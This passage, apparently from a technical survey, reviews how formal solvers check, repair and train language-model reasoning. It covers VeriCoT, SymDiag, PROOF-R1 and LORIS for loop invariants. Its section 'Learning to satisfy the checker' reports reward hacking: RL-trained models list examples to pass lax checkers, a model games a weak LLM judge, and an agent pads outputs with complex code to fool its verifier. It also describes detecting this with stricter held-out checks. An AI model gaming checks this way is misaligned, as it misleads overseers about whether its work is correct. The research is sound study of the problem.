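A failed check can also prompt the model to try again. When VeriCoT rejected a chain of thought, Feng and colleagues gave the model the verdict on each step, the formulas and the added premises, and asked it to revise the chain. VeriCoT then checked the new chain. The last row of the table is calculated from the reported figures and assumes that chains that passed the first time were left unchanged.

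| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2% → 60.1% | 25.3% → 33.4% | 15.2% → 25.2% |
| Correct answers, chains that passed (precision) | 94.1% → 90.1% | 84.3% → 86.3% | 87.0% → 85.5% |
| Correct answers, all chains | 75.8% → 74.1% | 81.4% → 82.0% | 80.0% → 81.4% |
| Correct answers, chains that passed only after revision | 78% | 93% | 84% |

Many more chains passed, but the answers hardly changed. Accuracy fell by about seven of 400 questions on ProofWriter and rose by about two and five questions on the other two datasets. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance.

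On ProofWriter, chains that passed after revision also had correct answers less often than chains that passed at the first attempt (78% compared with 94%). A system that repairs solutions should therefore record how many attempts each one took. The figures for the other datasets come from only about 28 and 37 revised chains.

A rising pass rate alone is a poor measure of repair, because accuracy can fall at the same time. A version of VeriCoT without premise generation had the largest rise in pass rate and the largest fall in accuracy. On ProofWriter, its pass rate rose from 3.3% to 30.7%, while its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 72.4%.

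Cui and colleagues measured repair by accuracy instead. Their system, SymDiag, told four models which step had failed and why, with evidence such as a counterexample, for up to four rounds. They report these patterns in the repair curves, which plot accuracy after each round:

- SymDiag's feedback produced the fastest gains and the highest final accuracy on all eight datasets.
- An LLM judge's comments helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off.
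- Telling the model only whether its answer was right helped very little.

The comparison with the LLM judge is fair in one important respect, because both methods used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write the feedback. That model is much larger than the four models that received the feedback, so some of the improvement may come from hints about the solution, which would fit the finding that smaller models benefited most. Each dataset had only 30 problems, so a single problem moves a curve by 3.3 percentage points. The curves also don't show whether the repaired reasoning was sound.

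### Training on solver verdicts

Verdicts can also be used to select training data. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on chains of thought written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one on randomly chosen chains and the other on chains that had passed VeriCoT. A further stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make the preferred output in a pair more likely. Each pair had one chain that passed and one that failed.

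| Training | BioASQ: passed | BioASQ: correct | ProofWriter: passed | ProofWriter: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 47.5% |
| Random chains | 22.9% | 78.5% | 24.6% | 47.3% |
| Chains that passed | 22.9% | 79.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Chains that passed, then preference pairs | 26.8% | 79.4% | 27.8% | 51.8% |

Selecting chains that passed, rather than random chains, raised accuracy by 1.2 and 3.8 points. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to the selected chains having correct answers more often, so filtering by a reference answer might work as well where one exists. The preference pairs raised pass rates by about four points but barely changed accuracy, so the model mainly learned to write chains that VeriCoT accepts.

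*Sequent-Prover* trains models to use Z3 while they solve a problem. A teacher model attempts each problem several times, writing SMT programs and revising them based on Z3's output. An attempt enters the training set only if its answer is correct and its program runs, isn't trivial and represents the problem's content. A smaller model learns to imitate these attempts, and preference training then teaches it to favour them over weaker ones.

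Across 37 benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 85.6% to 97.0%. The share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. A 27-billion-parameter model, which had little room to improve, went from 99.1% to 99.5%.

A smaller experiment on five hard benchmarks tested which parts of the training data mattered. After imitation training on full attempts, the small model solved 40.9% of the problems on all four tries, compared with 12.6% after training on final answers alone. Dropping the filters for trivial programs and missing content lowered the score only to 40.3%. These scores count correct answers, so the filters may have improved the formulas in ways the scores don't measure. According to the paper, no automatic check can certify that a formula preserves the meaning of a text.

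Reinforcement learning goes further by scoring the model's own attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In PROOF-R1, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, every step has to name its premises, its conclusion and the logical rule that connects them. The problems come with their premises already in formal notation, which removes one opportunity for mistranslation. A step earns:

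- 0 if it is malformed
- 0.1 if it is well formed but Z3 finds that the conclusion doesn't follow
- 0.3 if the conclusion follows but the step misuses the named rule or makes no progress
- 1 if it passes every test

PROOF-R1's training compares each step's score with the recent average for steps that use the same rule, so routine steps earn little. A conclusion that fails Z3's test can't support later steps, whereas VeriCoT lets later steps build on an ungrounded conclusion. PROOF-R1 also traces the final answer back to the steps it depends on, and only those steps share the reward for a correct answer.

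Two models with nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in the quality of their proofs. On ProverQA's hard problems, a version of Qwen3-8B trained without the step scores answered 90.3% correctly, but only 57.7% of its steps applied their rules properly. With the full method, the figures were 92.6% and 90.2%.

The improvement in steps is partly expected, because training rewarded the same test used in the evaluation. Results on other datasets are more informative. On ProofWriter, which was not part of the training, the full method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 80.9% to 94.9%. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained more there, from 48.7% to 67.3%, but after training only 58.7% of its steps on the hard ProverQA problems followed from their premises.

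### Learning to satisfy the checker

Training against a checker also rewards whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this with puzzles that ask for a general rule separating eastbound trains from westbound ones. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A model can answer in two ways:

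```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

eastbound(train0).
```

The upper answer is the rule that trains with a red car go east, while the lower one only repeats the example. Both label the given trains correctly, so a checker that tests only those labels accepts both.

To tell a rule from a list of particular trains, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and ran the same answer again. A rule still works after the renaming, but a list that refers to train0 fails because no train has that name anymore. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, often gave lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which weren't, never did. GPT-5-mini gave no lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

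Those models differ in many ways besides their training, so the team also trained two copies of one model with different checkers. The share of answers that passed only by listing examples grew during training with the lax checker but stayed near zero with the checker that renamed the objects. This is good evidence that the lax checker caused the behaviour, though only for one kind of puzzle.

Model judges have the same weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge earned sharply rising scores from it, but its scores from a panel of reference judges rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel more often, both scores rose together, but the panel still judged between 15% and 28% of the newly credited items to be wrong. An agent trained against *Gaia2*'s verifier learned to fill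 its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this.

Developers can detect such behaviour by also scoring answers with a stricter check that isn't used in training, then comparing that score with the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) does this in an experiment that bases the reward on only the last part of each answer and separately tests the whole answer. If the reward rises and the stricter score doesn't, the model is exploiting the checker. For circuits, the stricter check could require the opposite current direction or use new component values.

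### When a final check limits the damage

A faulty step checker does less harm if its verdicts only guide the search for an answer and a reliable program accepts or rejects the answer. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, LORIS, for proving properties of computer programs. Proving something about a loop usually requires a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass.

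In one example, a counter j starts at 1 and goes up by one on each pass until it exceeds m. Another variable, a, starts at 0 and changes by one on each pass, up or down. The goal is to prove that a ends between −m and m. The system worked like this:

1. A language model proposed that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and that j is at least 1.
2. Frama-C, a program that verifies C code, confirmed these invariants but couldn't prove the goal from them.
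3. The model wrote out its reasoning, which included the claim that j = m + 1 when the loop ends.
4. A separate session of the model translated each step into a formula. The solver found that j > m doesn't imply j = m + 1.
5. With this feedback, the model added the missing invariant, j ≤ m + 1, and Frama-C accepted the proof.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs. The better of two earlier systems, which used counterexamples as feedback, solved 414 with the same model. About 41% of the successful runs needed at least one round of feedback.

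In ten randomly chosen runs, Li and colleagues found that 90 of 108 steps had correct translations. Some of the other translations left out a condition, and some turned the command "increase x by one" into the impossible equation x = x + 1. Such errors can make the model try to fix a mistake it didn't make, or hide a real one. But LORIS never accepts an invariant until Frama-C has proved it, so a bad translation can only delay the run, which ends without an answer if it reaches the ten-minute limit.

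This protection depends on the problem being stated formally from the start. For the final check, Frama-C reads the C program and the property to prove directly, without a language model translating them first. A circuit problem has the same protection if the examiner supplies a correct netlist and ngspice tests each revised answer against it, but not if the model writes the netlist from a diagram.
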